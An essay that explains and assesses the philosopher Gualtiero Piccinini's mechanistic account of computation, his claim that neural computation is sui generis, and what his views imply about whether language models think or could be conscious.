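# Gualtiero Piccinini on whether artificial systems can have minds

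## What Piccinini means by computation and cognition

Gualtiero Piccinini is a philosopher of mind and computation at the University of Missouri in Columbia. His *Physical Computation* (2015) presents a theory of what it takes for a physical thing to compute, and *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* (2020) applies that theory to the brain. In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), he and the engineer Neal Anderson tightened the conditions under which a physical process counts as a computation.

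Much of cognitive science rests on the idea that thinking is a kind of computing. Piccinini accepts this idea in a form that leaves open whether a computer thinks. He holds that there are several kinds of computing, that brains do a kind of their own, and that a mind probably involves more than computing. What these claims imply for machines depends on what he means by "computation". He uses the word more broadly than many computer scientists do and more narrowly than some philosophers do.

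### What makes a physical system compute

Being able to model a river with a computer program does not mean that the river computes, but some philosophical theories have trouble explaining why. On the "simple mapping" view, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, a system computes whenever its physical states correspond to the states of a computation. In *Computation in Physical Systems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Piccinini gives the example of a rock that passes through four temperatures as it warms in the morning sun. If we label the first and third temperatures "0" and the second and fourth "1", the rock goes through the sequence 0101, just as a simple circuit that keeps inverting its own output would, so on this view the rock computes.

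Piccinini's alternative, the mechanistic account, is stricter. It defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate a medium-independent vehicle according to a rule, a definition the philosopher Oron Shagrir quotes in a *Review of Physical Computation*.

A *mechanism* is a set of components whose organized activities produce what the whole does, as the adders and registers of a pocket calculator produce sums. Its *function* is what it is for. Matteo Colombo explains in a review of *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* that, for Piccinini, a component has a function if it regularly contributes to some goal of an organism, whether a biological goal such as survival or another kind. A calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 has malfunctioned because it failed to perform its function, but a rock that warms slowly has no function to fail at.

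The *vehicle* is the physical state or signal on which the mechanism operates, such as a row of voltages in a chip. A *rule* is a mapping from inputs and internal states to outputs. The system need not store the rule as a program, and nobody needs to have written it down. Piccinini's *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) gives the example of rectified linear summation, which adds up the inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Inputs of 3 and −1 yield 2, and inputs of 3 and −5 yield 0.

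Piccinini's definition of computation does not mention meaning. In a blog post, *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, he argues that a system can compute whether or not its states stand for anything, though he thinks that neural computations typically do operate on representations. One can therefore establish that a machine computes without establishing that it understands anything. Many philosophers have instead followed Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of a computational view of thought, in holding that there is no computation without representation.

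This definition may be so general that it counts too many things as computing. In the comments on another post, *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Eric Thomson, a neuroscientist who has worked with Piccinini, asked whether even simple enzymes might count. Medium independence could exclude them, since an enzyme's function is to act on particular molecules. Anderson and Piccinini's 2024 book adds the requirement that a physical state realizes a computational state only if each is equally informative about the course of the computation. The rock's temperature is too informative because it reveals whether the rock has reached the first "0" or the second, which the symbol "0" alone does not.

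### Mousetraps and messages

A mousetrap can work by spring, glue or electricity. Philosophers call this *multiple realizability*, meaning that different kinds of mechanism produce the same capacity. But every mousetrap must act on mice, while a message in Morse code is not tied to one kind of thing. It can travel by sound, by radio or on paper, because it only needs a medium that can hold short signals, long signals and gaps.

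A Morse code message is *medium independent*, which is a stronger condition than being multiply realizable. In *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, Piccinini explains that the definition of a medium-independent process mentions only certain "degrees of freedom" of the medium, meaning the ways in which it can vary, and leaves open what the medium is. Apart from a few odd cases, whatever is medium independent is also multiply realizable, but the reverse does not hold. Mousetraps are multiply realizable without being medium independent, and so is digestion, since it has to break down food. A medium-independent process still can't use just any material. Morse code, for example, needs a medium in which long signals can be told from short ones.

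In his early work, Piccinini counted only the processing of strings of digits as computation, so analog computers were computers only in a loose sense. He dropped this restriction because neuroscientists and others use the word more widely, and he adapted the idea of medium independence from the philosopher Justin Garson to say what the wider uses have in common. Under the old definition, denying that brains are digital would have meant denying that they compute at all. Fodor, who kept the narrow usage, drew that conclusion about neural processes in correspondence with Piccinini in 2005.

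Neurons signal mainly by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, and the rate or timing of those spikes appears to make the most difference to cognition. Rates and timings can occur in media other than ions and cell membranes, so on the broader definition, neural mechanisms compute if they have the function of transforming rates or timings according to rules.

Several philosophers dispute the condition on which this argument depends. Corey Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, distinguishes two readings of "medium independence" and argues that the account fails on both. Mazviita Chirimuuta's objection, in *The Case Against Medium Independence* (2024), concerns the brain. Chirimuuta argues that biological cognition has to be energy-efficient, and that a physical system can be efficient only by exploiting properties it has at a particular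 scale, so a code that could run at any scale would be inefficient.

Piccinini had already granted part of this in *Neurocognitive Mechanisms: Some Clarifications* (2022), where he accepts that some medium-dependent phenomena affect neural computation but insists that computation must be medium independent. He reconciles the two by separating a computation from its implementation. Every actual computation runs in some medium, which determines its speed and energy use, but the same computation could run in another medium at a different speed or with different energy use. This is a fair answer to the point about efficiency, because a less efficient copy still performs the same computation. It does not establish that spike rates and timings capture everything in neural tissue that matters to cognition, which only neuroscience can show.

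Colombo, who co-wrote a book with Piccinini, also sees a gap here. He suggests that medium independence comes in degrees and asks what degrees of freedom the brain's electrochemical signals have. If he is right, brains may also compute only to a degree, and a device made of other materials might reproduce some brain functions more faithfully than others.

### Why neural computation is neither digital nor analog

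The first people to model the brain as a computing system in the modern sense were the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, in 1943. As Piccinini recounts in *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, they started from the discovery that a neuron either fires or does not. They concluded that neurons are on-off devices and that networks of them are digital computing systems. Piccinini keeps the conclusion that brains compute and rejects the conclusion that they do so digitally, a position he had reached by the time of *Computational Explanation and Mechanistic Explanation of Mind* (2007). He developed the argument with the biophysicist Sonya Bahar. Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, reason from these premises:

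1. Digital computation requires strings of digits.
2. Analog computation requires continuous signals.
3. Typical neural signals, such as spike trains, are graded like continuous signals but consist of discrete elements, the spikes.
4. Typical neural signals are therefore neither strings of digits nor continuous signals, and neural computation is *sui generis*, of its own kind.

Piccinini defines a digit as a discrete event that belongs to one of finitely many types the system itself can reliably tell apart, and that has a definite place in a sequence. A system made of discrete spikes is therefore not necessarily digital.

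Spikes fit this definition badly because the digits assigned to them depend on how an observer divides time into bins. Suppose a neuron fires at 3, 7 and 18 milliseconds. If the first 20 milliseconds are divided into 5-millisecond bins, with 1 for a bin that contains a spike and 0 for an empty one, the result is 1101. With 10-millisecond bins, it is 11. With 5-millisecond bins that start at 2.5 milliseconds instead of 0, it is 1001. The neuron's activity is the same in every case. In *Rate vs. timing (XVII) Analog vs. digital*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that a spike is better described as a timed event than as a binary digit, because digits enter a computer in a regular sequence while spikes arrive at irregular moments in continuous time.

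With narrow enough time bins, a digital description can approximate a spike train as closely as anyone likes, but the same is true of the flow of a river. For Piccinini, whether a spike train is a digital signal depends on what the rest of the nervous system responds to. He holds that it responds to the frequency of spikes or to their fairly exact timing, and neither is a feature of a digital signal. In a digital circuit, a pulse that arrives slightly late is either still the same digit or an error.

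A better reply for defenders of digital cognition is to grant everything about single spikes and hold that digits appear at a higher level, in the organized activity of large populations of neurons. The voltages in a laptop also vary continuously, but the laptop is digital because its circuits treat one range of voltages as 1 and another as 0. These theorists add that their case rests on behavior and on the success of digital models in explaining it, not on neurons, and they admit that they do not know how the brain implements the digits. Refuting particular proposals about the implementation therefore does not refute their case. Linguists who posit a mental grammar and psychologists who model perception as statistical inference often cannot say how neurons carry out the work either.

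Two anonymous readers of Piccinini's language-of-thought paper raised a version of this objection, proposing that neural tissue might run a digital "virtual machine", as one computer can imitate another. Piccinini answers that a virtual machine, in the engineer's sense, consists of data and instructions stored at addresses in the memory of a machine that is already digital. The proposal therefore assumes that the brain has digital hardware, which is the point in dispute.

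His answer works against virtual machines in the strict sense. It is weaker against the looser possibility that groups of neurons settle into a small number of stable states that function as digits for other groups. This could happen even though spike trains are graded, and finding out whether it does requires studying the neural populations. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, Piccinini limits his claim to "the general case" and calls the existence of digital or nearly digital exceptions an interesting empirical question.

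Some researchers think the exceptions are important. In *Digital computing through randomness and order in neural networks*, Pitti, Weidmann and Quoy (2022) propose that the brain codes and decodes by digital computation. In their model, neurons with random connections register only the relative order of their inputs and then combine their votes, and the network reconstructs sequences without error. This shows that networks could work this way, but not that brains do.

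In *The Coding Question* (2017), a paper about memory, the psychologist C. R. Gallistel argues that a good code has a few elements that carry different messages in different orders, as DNA does, and that nobody has proposed such a code for the changeable connections between neurons. He cites recordings which imply that single cells in the cerebellum can time and remember an interval, and he looks for the memory inside the cell. If Gallistel is right, part of the brain's computing uses vehicles other than spike trains, and an argument about spike trains would not apply to that part.

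The claim that neural computation is not analog depends more on definitions. Piccinini argues in his post that neural signals are not analog, since they consist mostly of all-or-none spikes and analog signals are continuous. Maley, who has written several papers with him, defines analog computation differently and concludes that brains are analog computers. Piccinini says he agrees, given that definition. They therefore disagree more about the word "analog" than about the brain, and a reader could as easily call neural computation a hybrid. Piccinini's substantive claim is that neither the mathematics of digital computation nor that of analog computation fits neural signals, and that neuroscientists need theories designed for those signals.

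Piccinini and Bahar also conclude that theories of cognition built on non-neural notions of computation need to be replaced or reinterpreted. This conclusion follows less easily. An economist who explains inflation by growth in the money supply would not improve the explanation by describing the gears of the printing presses, and a psychologist may say the same about neurons. Piccinini concedes that a good explanation includes only the details that make the most difference, but he has no precise test for which those are. His argument therefore gives psychologists a reason to check their models against neuroscience, but it does not show that a model that ignores neurons explains nothing.

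### Cognition is not the whole mind

Piccinini defends the Computational Theory of Cognition on this basis. In *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, he describes it as the view that neural computations largely explain cognition. He uses "cognition" to mean processes such as reasoning, planning, imagining and making decisions.

Piccinini distinguishes this claim from the Computational Theory of Mind, by which he means the stronger claim that the whole mind is computational, including phenomenal consciousness, or what experience feels like. Other philosophers use the term more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Computational Theory of Mind*, for example, also counts people as computationalists if they apply the theory only to certain important mental processes. Piccinini is a computationalist by that standard but not by his own, since he favors a noncomputational form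 of functionalism about consciousness. The distinction matters for machines because evidence that a system reasons by computing would support the claim that it has cognition but leave open whether it feels anything.

The term "sui generis" describes the vehicles of neural computation, which are graded trains of discrete spikes. It does not by itself imply that only neurons can carry them. Neural computation is still computation, so by Piccinini's definition it is medium independent. A device made of silicon or some other material could in principle perform it if its signals varied in the right ways and its parts had the right organization. The 2013 argument, if sound, shows that the brain is not in general a digital computer. It does not settle whether a digital computer could think by computing in its own way.

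## Whether computers, neural networks and language models can think

Someone who accepts Piccinini's account of the brain might reason as follows:

1. Biological cognition is neural computation.
2. Digital computers do not perform neural computation.
3. Therefore, digital computers cannot think.

The conclusion follows only if all cognition must work the way biological cognition does. Mammals take in oxygen through lungs, but that does not show that trout, which have gills instead, cannot take in oxygen. Piccinini's theory does not supply the missing premise. In *The Resilience of Computationalism* (2010), he takes the general claim that computation explains cognition and restates it for biological organisms, whose cognitive processes he explains by neural computation. That leaves open whether anything else thinks in another way.

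In *Non-Computational Functionalism*, Piccinini (2018) considers what consciousness might contribute to cognition. Nervous systems may need it to combine information from different sources into one percept, though he writes that the same functions might occur unconsciously through "other, non-biological forms of cognition". Some kinds of thought, such as some creative thought, may require consciousness in any system, in which case an artificial agent could replicate them only if it were conscious. Or consciousness may contribute nothing. Piccinini does not choose between these possibilities, but none of them rules out every kind of cognition in an unconscious machine.

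Piccinini's premises seem to allow for a digital computer that thinks, though he does not draw that conclusion himself. The strongest version of the computational theory that he states in the 2018 paper is that cognition has a computational nature, and digital computation is one kind of computation. A defender of the missing premise could argue that if thought turns out to be neural computation, a machine that only behaves as if it were thinking would be like pyrite, which looks like gold but is a different substance. Piccinini's definitions give this argument little support, because the processes he counts as cognition, such as reasoning and planning, are things a system does, whatever it uses to do them.

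### Networks that compute and networks that do not

Artificial neural networks are systems of simple connected units, loosely modeled on neurons. Piccinini's conference paper *Connectionist Computation* (2007) lists three claims about them that cannot all be true: these networks compute, computing requires executing a program, and these networks do not execute programs. Piccinini rejects the second claim. In a blog post with the same title, he explains that the philosopher Martin Roth had instead rejected the third.

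Suppose a small neural network receives two signals, each 0 or 1, and has to output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. One middle unit switches on if at least one input is 1, and another switches on only if both are. The output unit switches on if the first middle unit is on and the second is off. Inputs of 1 and 0 therefore yield 1, and inputs of 1 and 1 yield 0. The network computes because it follows a rule for transforming digits, even though it contains no list of instructions.

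Piccinini (2008), in *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't*, argues that some networks compute in a classical way, others compute in a nonclassical way, and still others do not compute at all. He places ordinary digital computers in the first group because they are very large networks of logic gates. He thought that brains might well belong in the third group, but he was then using "computation" in the narrow sense of computer science. Under the broader definition he had adopted by 2013, brains do compute, though not digitally.

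We therefore learn very little about something from its being called a neural network, since even a laptop qualifies as one. To find out whether an artificial network computes, and how, we have to examine the signals its units exchange and what the units do with them. The 2008 paper also gives no reason to treat computing in the narrow sense as a test for thinking, since brains think and Piccinini suspected that they don't compute in that sense.

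### Language models and the language of thought

Piccinini's most direct remarks on language models come in his 2025 paper on the language of thought hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Fodor made famous in 1975, is that at least some thinking uses internal representations built like sentences, with parts that act as subjects and predicates and combine into larger wholes. In the *Classical* version, the brain encodes these representations in digits and processes them roughly as a computer processes code. In a *Nonclassical* version, the representations are still language-like, but the brain encodes and processes them nondigitally. Piccinini points out that cursive handwriting is also a nondigital way of encoding language.

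He rejects the Classical version and accepts a modest Nonclassical one for humans. His argument relies on four levels at which one can analyze a computing system:

- **Computational:** what the system computes, such as the product of two numbers.
- **Algorithmic:** the procedure and representations it uses, such as working out partial products and adding them up.
- **Architecture:** the organized components that carry out the procedure, such as a processor and a memory.
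- **Hardware:** the physical technology, such as microchips or vacuum tubes.

The vision scientist David Marr left architecture out of his influential 1982 scheme of levels, although he and Tomaso Poggio had included it in 1976. Piccinini puts it back because each level limits the others. An algorithm needs an architecture that can run it, and an architecture needs suitable hardware. A system without components that act as logic gates cannot have the architecture of an ordinary computer, however it behaves.

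We can infer much less about the lower levels from behavior, because indefinitely many algorithms can compute the same function. Piccinini uses this point against psychologists who infer a Classical architecture from models that match people's errors and reaction times. It also applies to tests of artificial intelligence. A language model that solves a logic puzzle may not have solved it as a person would, but it may still have reasoned its way to the answer, even if it is built very differently from a brain.

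Piccinini uses language models in the paper mainly as evidence about humans. Some defenders of the Classical view have argued that only a Classical architecture could acquire and process language. Piccinini replies that the best models of language processing are deep neural networks (networks with many layers), which use continuous representations. He also counts their success as evidence that neural computation does not depend on living tissue, because they reproduce some of the brain's principles in very different physical systems.

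In a footnote, he lists four ways in which large language models are Nonclassical:

1. They encode information as values on many continuous scales, not as digits.
2. They do not encode grammatical structure explicitly. They compress statistical patterns at many scales, from fragments of words to the topic of a whole text.
3. They process this information with nondigital operations, such as matrix multiplication and attention weights, which set how much one part of a text affects the processing of another.
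4. They learn by association and not by explicitly testing hypotheses.

Being Nonclassical is not the same as thinking, but the listed features do undercut the argument that language models merely shuffle symbols according to rules of grammar, as older symbolic programs did. These features make language models more like brains than those programs were, though Piccinini notes that many differences remain.

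Two other remarks come closer to crediting machines with cognition. Piccinini writes that deep networks can match and sometimes surpass "human cognitive capacities". He also writes that language models directly confirm that a language of thought exists, in a generic form, to the extent that their internal states mirror the structure of language. He defines the language of thought hypothesis as a claim about cognitive states, so a strict reader could infer that he thinks language models have such states. But he may only mean that they show that this kind of processing is possible, and a conditional remark made in passing is weak evidence of his view.

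### Continuous numbers on digital chips

Piccinini says that language models encode information nondigitally, which is odd because the chips that run them are digital. A chip might store the value 0.73, for example, as a string of 16 bits, which allows 65,536 patterns, and use logic gates to multiply it by another number. Each bit belongs to one of two types and has a definite place in the string, so it is a digit by Piccinini's definition. He does not explain in his paper how both descriptions can be true.

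The four levels suggest that "nondigital" may describe a language model's algorithm and not the chip it runs on. At the algorithmic level, the model's mathematics concerns continuous quantities, which the bits in the hardware only approximate. Engineers can often store a model's numbers with fewer bits and get nearly the same behavior, which suggests that the exact digits matter little as long as the numbers stay close to the intended values.

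But this reading fits poorly with Piccinini's own arguments about brains. He decides whether a signal is digital by what the rest of the system responds to. A chip's circuits respond to digits, and changing a single bit can turn a small number into an enormous one. He also holds that a general-purpose analog computer must have hardware that performs analog operations. By that standard, a chip made of logic gates performs digital operations, and a language model is a Nonclassical network simulated by a Classical machine. The model resembles a virtual machine in the strict sense he uses against his critics.

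The tokens that language models read and write are also digits, because they are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, arranged in a definite order. Elsewhere in the paper, Piccinini describes a spectrum from fixed networks of logic gates to adaptable networks that encode everything nondigitally. He places networks in a "grey area" if their inputs and outputs are digital but the steps in between are not. Language models seem to belong there, yet he calls them Nonclassical without qualification in the footnote.

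Piccinini says that how one classifies networks in the grey area does not much matter, because he is interested in brains. The classification would matter a great deal to someone who thought that a machine must compute as brains do to think. If other forms of cognition are possible, a language model's digital hardware is not a reason to deny that it can think.

### Where the meaning of a machine's states comes from

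Piccinini's theory of meaning is a more serious obstacle for language models than his theory of computation. In *Situated Neural Representations*, Piccinini (2022) starts from the fact that "burro" means "butter" in Italian and "donkey" in Spanish. The word gets its meaning from the people who use it, so its content is *derivative*. The states inside those people's heads cannot all get their content from another user, or the explanation would never end, so some of them must have *original* content.

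Piccinini holds that original content comes from the way brains learn. A brain builds a running simulation of the body and its surroundings, uses it to guide movement, and corrects it with the feedback that movement produces. Roughly, a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about. Suppose an animal sees a shape on a dark night and its brain activates the representation it uses for cows. The brain then predicts how the shape will look from closer up and what sound it will make. If the shape neighs, the representation for horses predicts better, and a brain that is working properly switches to it. The first representation was a mistake by the brain's own standard, and no outside interpreter is needed to make it one.

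The programmer of a conventional computer has to make sure that the operations suit the meaning of the data, because the processor's operations don't depend on what the data mean, or on whether they mean anything. Artificial neural networks are closer to brains, because training shapes their representations and the operations on them at the same time, so the two fit each other automatically. Piccinini calls this an important step toward original content, but says the system must also have a body, act in an environment and receive continuous feedback from both.

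He compares this "active learning" with the main ways of training networks. In supervised learning, an outside agent calculates the network's errors and adjusts it, but no outside agent does this for a brain. In self-supervised learning, a network predicts one part of its data from another, much as brains predict their inputs, but it gets no feedback about the effects of its own actions. Reinforcement learning adds rewards for successful actions, but ordinary networks rely on an external signal, while animals have several kinds of internal reward and punishment signals. Piccinini also observed in 2022 that networks learned too slowly to master realistic tasks in the real world, so engineers trained them in simulations first.

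Piccinini does not apply the theory to language models, but its implications for them are fairly clear. A model trained only to predict the next token in a text learns by self-supervision, has no body, and gets no feedback on the effects of its actions. On his account, any meaning in its states would probably be derivative, coming from the people who write and read the text.

A language model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message is a harder case, because it receives feedback on its actions. Reinforcement learning on such tasks also changes the network in response to that feedback. But the environment consists of software and the reward still comes from outside, so this meets at best part of what Piccinini requires. He does not specify how much of a body would be enough.

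A robot could come closer. It would need to learn a simulation of its own body and surroundings, tell the two apart, and use copies of its motor commands to predict changes in its sensory inputs. It would also have to keep learning while it acted. None of this obviously requires living cells, and Piccinini allows that artifacts can have functions. But he also requires affect, in the basic sense of internal signals that evaluate a situation against the organism's needs. It is unclear whether a robot has needs of its own or only the goals its makers gave it.

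Other philosophers require less for representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that an internal state represents something if the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables the system to behave reliably with respect to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. Yetman argues that language models meet these conditions in at least some cases and are not just looking up memorized text, but takes no position on whether their representations amount to thoughts.

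These positions are compatible. Yetman illustrates the conditions with a map of Toronto, which helps a person find the way. The map's content is derivative by Piccinini's standard because it depends on the people who make and read it. A language model could likewise contain representations that guide its behavior but lack original content.

The disagreement that matters for machine thought is therefore whether a thinker needs original content. Piccinini's regress argument shows that some thinkers must have it, but not that all must. If humans have original content, the regress stops with them, and a machine might think with meanings it got from humans. Piccinini also argues that such a machine would lack something important. He holds that in a brain, a state's content is part of its causal power, so the content itself helps to produce behavior. In a conventional computer, what the data mean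 makes no difference to how the processor handles them. A verdict on language models would depend in large part on whether a trained network is more like the brain or the computer in this respect.

### What Piccinini has said about machine minds

Piccinini does not appear to have stated in print whether he thinks language models have minds, but he has engaged with the subject. His CV lists a master's thesis on logical reasoning in language models that he supervised in 2024. In June 2025, he was the discussant for a talk by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez on language models and the computational theory of mind, and he gave an interview to the *Scientific Sense* podcast the same month.

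Piccinini made his plainest public comments on machine minds in a discussion with two computer scientists at his university, UMSL Daily's *Why your phone won't become self-aware and other fears about AI* (2019). Asked whether a computer could reproduce the mind's processes, he answered that we understand some mental powers, such as consciousness and the ability to create ideas, too poorly to know how to begin replicating them. He said computers had done creative things "to a degree" but had not made the kind of complex creative products that people make.

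Piccinini's June 2019 comment on creativity is now out of date, at least for mathematics. AI systems have since found original proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. By his reasoning about behavior and architecture, these proofs show what a machine can produce, but not whether it produced them through anything like human thought.

He also distinguished two meanings of "the singularity", the point at which machines overtake people. Machines become more intelligent than humans in both senses, but they also develop fully conscious minds in the stronger sense and are not conscious in the weaker one. The distinction fits his view that intelligence and consciousness may exist without each other.

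At the time, Piccinini thought people should fear other people. Referring to the 2016 US election, he warned that those with bad intentions could use AI to exploit or manipulate the public on a large scale, a danger that does not depend on whether AI can think. He called for barriers to protect the public and did not want elections to go to whichever party had the most control over technology designed for manipulation.

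## Whether a computer could be conscious

Piccinini's theory of cognition leaves open whether a machine that reasons by computing could also feel anything. The answer depends partly on whether consciousness is a kind of computing. He thinks that, because they confused two views about the mind, philosophers have often assumed consciousness is a kind of computing.

### Square roots and corks

Functionalism is the view that the mind is an aspect of the brain's functional organization, meaning its parts, what they do and how they work together. Computational functionalism adds that the functions that matter are all computations, so that the mind is the brain's software. People often assume that anyone who accepts functionalism must accept computational functionalism too. Piccinini calls this "a bad mistake" in his 2018 paper on noncomputational functionalism, for the following reasons:

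1. If functionalism is true, consciousness is a matter of the functions that a system's parts perform and how those parts are organized.
2. Computations are only some of the functions that a mechanism can perform.
3. Consciousness could therefore depend on functions that are not computations.
4. Functionalism therefore does not entail computational functionalism.

In *Consciousness, Computation, and Cognition*, a blog post about his 2020 book, Piccinini (2021) illustrates the second premise by contrasting finding square roots with lifting corks out of bottlenecks. A device that takes in 9 and returns 3 has found a square root, whether it represents the numbers with voltages, beads or neural spikes. Lifting a cork, however, means having a specific physical effect on a specific kind of object. A computer can calculate exactly how much force the cork requires without lifting it.

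If consciousness is entirely a matter of computation, as finding a square root is, any system that performs the right computations is conscious. If it is even partly noncomputational, as lifting a cork is, a system could perform all the same computations without being conscious.

The second premise would be false if everything a mechanism did counted as computing. In *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, Piccinini (2004) traces the confusion partly to the assumption that everything can be described as computing, and partly to the assumption that psychologists who break the mind down into functions are describing computations. On his mechanistic account, the first assumption is false, since a stomach has a function but does not compute.

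The argument is valid, but it shows only that a functionalist may deny that consciousness is computation, not that the denial is correct. In *The Mind as Neural Software?* (2010), Piccinini says he wants to clarify what these views claim and what evidence bears on them, not to judge how plausible they are.

### Five views of consciousness

Piccinini (2021), in *The Myth of Mind Uploading*, lists five positions on what consciousness is:

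- **Computational functionalism:** consciousness consists only of medium-independent functions, which means computation and information processing.
- **Noncomputational functionalism:** consciousness consists of functions, at least some of which depend on a specific physical medium, as lifting corks does.
- **Reductive structuralism:** consciousness consists of physical qualities at a low level, such as that of neurons or their parts.
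- **Nonreductive structuralism:** consciousness consists of physical qualities at a higher level, such as that of large brain systems.
- **Epiphenomenalist property dualism:** consciousness is not physical and has no physical effects.

The list leaves out the view that a nonphysical mind moves the body, because Piccinini's broad definition of "physical" rules it out. He counts as physical the ordinary objects that people can see and touch, whatever composes them or is composed of them, and anything else that changes their physical properties. A soul that could raise an arm would therefore count as physical. People who believe in such souls could reply that he has relabeled their view without refuting it, but he says he cannot make sense of a nonphysical thing with physical effects.

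Philosophers have usually presented the choice as between computational functionalism and the type-identity theory, on which each type of conscious state is identical to a type of low-level physical state. If pain is a particular kind of activity in human nerve cells, for example, an animal with very different nerve cells could not feel pain. Noncomputational functionalism avoids this result because it identifies consciousness with higher-level properties, which different kinds of low-level mechanism may be able to produce. Piccinini adds that it might turn out that only one kind of structure can produce these properties.

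Performing the right computations would be enough to make a computer conscious if computational functionalism were true, or if consciousness were a nonphysical by-product that happened to arise from computation. On the other views, a computer would need something besides its program.

### Qualities and causal powers

A sugar cube's shape is a *quality*, a way the cube is on its own. Its solubility is a *causal power*, a capacity to do something under the right conditions, in this case to dissolve in water. Piccinini warns readers not to confuse qualities in this sense with "qualia", philosophers' term for the felt features of experience. The question is whether those felt features are, at least in part, physical qualities.

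Functionalists explain mental states by their causal powers. Piccinini came to doubt that this is enough, because consciousness does not feel like just a set of causal roles. In his blog post, he writes that if anything appears to have a qualitative character, consciousness does. A related worry in the 2018 paper is that computation is too "extrinsic" to account for consciousness. A computing system responds only to differences between parts of its vehicles (the physical states it processes), so a chip in which low and high voltages swapped roles would compute the same thing. But the way red looks does not seem to consist only of its differences from other colors.

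Piccinini has leaned further toward qualities over time. In 2018 he used "noncomputational functionalism" to cover theories with and without irreducible qualities, and admitted the label was slightly misleading. In the blog post, he calls it plausible that consciousness involves qualities and says that such a view, strictly speaking, goes beyond functionalism. His CV lists a September 2021 talk called "Qualitativism: Consciousness Consists of Physical Qualities". The University of Sussex's *Spring 2023* (2023) seminar program includes the abstract of a later talk on joint work with Anderson. In it, Piccinini argues more cautiously that consciousness "most likely involves physical qualities", which he describes as aspects of physical reality that outstrip its causal powers.

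How consciousness seems to us is weak evidence for this conclusion. A functionalist can reply that experience might seem qualitative because of how the brain represents its own states, and that it would seem that way with or without irreducible qualities. If there is more to qualities than causal powers, they are also hard to detect, since two systems with the same powers would behave the same way and give the same reports. Piccinini reduces this difficulty in *The Myth of Mind Uploading* by assuming that objects need appropriate qualities to have their powers. But he leaves open exactly how qualities and powers are related, and a theory of machine consciousness based on qualities would need to explain this.

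### How confident he is

In his 2018 paper, Piccinini describes noncomputational functionalism as a view on which "no amount of computation is sufficient for phenomenal consciousness". He is explaining what the view implies, not denying that computers could be conscious. He concludes only that functionalism is consistent with consciousness being noncomputational.

Piccinini is more critical of computational functionalism in *The Myth of Mind Uploading*, saying he knows of no good reason to believe it. He suspects that its defenders accept it because they think it follows from functionalism. He also finds the arguments for functionalism, such as multiple realizability, much more plausible for cognition than for consciousness. Yet he concludes only "tentatively" that a simulated brain, or an artificial one that extends current digital technology, is unlikely to be conscious. This caution is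 appropriate because a lack of good arguments for a view does not show that it is false.

In 2018, Piccinini suggested that consciousness is a large-scale physical state that certain mechanisms, such as human brains, bring about. Other physical systems may be able to bring it about too if they have the right causal powers, but nobody knows which powers those are.

Piccinini's view leaves open the possibility that a computer could be conscious partly because of its hardware. A working chip computes, but it also conducts current, gives off heat and produces electromagnetic fields. If one of these processes contributed to consciousness, the same program might produce experience on one machine and none on another. Piccinini does not suggest that this happens.

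### What consciousness might contribute to thought

Even if consciousness is not computation, it could affect what a computing machine can think. Piccinini allows that some forms of thought may require consciousness in any system. If they do, an unconscious machine could never have them, however much it computed.

If consciousness is not wholly computational, that would also limit Piccinini's Computational Theory of Cognition, because computation could not fully explain any cognition that requires consciousness. Piccinini can accept this because he claims only that neural computations *largely* explain cognition, but his theory explains less the more that thinking depends on consciousness.

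Consciousness might also have no useful role. Piccinini reasons that because it arises spontaneously and is not under our intentional control, any purpose it serves must be biological, such as survival or reproduction. But it could be an evolutionary accident that persisted, or a by-product, as the redness of blood is a by-product of the molecule that carries oxygen. If so, a machine without consciousness would be no less intelligent.

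### Replacing neurons one at a time

Piccinini says he knows of no good reason to believe computational functionalism. This is surprising, because the philosopher David Chalmers has offered a well-known one. Chalmers asks us to imagine that surgeons replace a woman's neurons, one by one, with chips that respond to their neighbors exactly as the neurons did. Her muscles receive the same signals as before, so her behavior does not change.

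If she is no longer conscious once all her neurons have been replaced, her consciousness either vanished when the surgeons replaced a particular neuron, which seems arbitrary, or faded along the way. If it faded, at some stage she saw a tomato as washed-out pink while sincerely insisting that it looked as red as ever. She was attentive and rational but wrong about almost everything she was experiencing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes her experience would not fade, and that a system with the right functional organization is conscious whatever it is made of.

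In his 2021 paper, Piccinini grants that a replacement precisely functionally equivalent to the brain would probably be conscious. But the paper suggests that if noncomputational functionalism is true, such a replacement must also perform the brain's noncomputational functions, and chips that merely send the right signals might not.

This reply explains why her consciousness might fade, but it does not remove the implausible stage in the middle. Piccinini could deny that this stage would occur by arguing that the missing functions affect the brain's signals in ways no chip could reproduce. If so, the surgery would change her behavior, and the thought experiment would fail. But he gives no evidence for this strong claim about neurons.

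He could also accept that the woman would be mistaken. Her judgments about her experience are part of her cognition, and if cognition is computation, the chips could keep producing those judgments after the experience was gone. This fits his separation of cognition from consciousness. But it implies that our reports of our experiences come from a process that could run just as well without the experiences, which makes it harder to explain how we know we are conscious. Chalmers's argument is therefore a substantial reason to prefer the computational version of functionalism, though it does not refute the noncomputational one.

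### The missing function

Another objection is that Piccinini never identifies the noncomputational function that consciousness is supposed to require. He admits in *The Myth of Mind Uploading* that "we have little to no idea about what those functions might be". The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar complaint about people who think consciousness requires a biological substrate. He writes in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that it is not always clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why that property matters.

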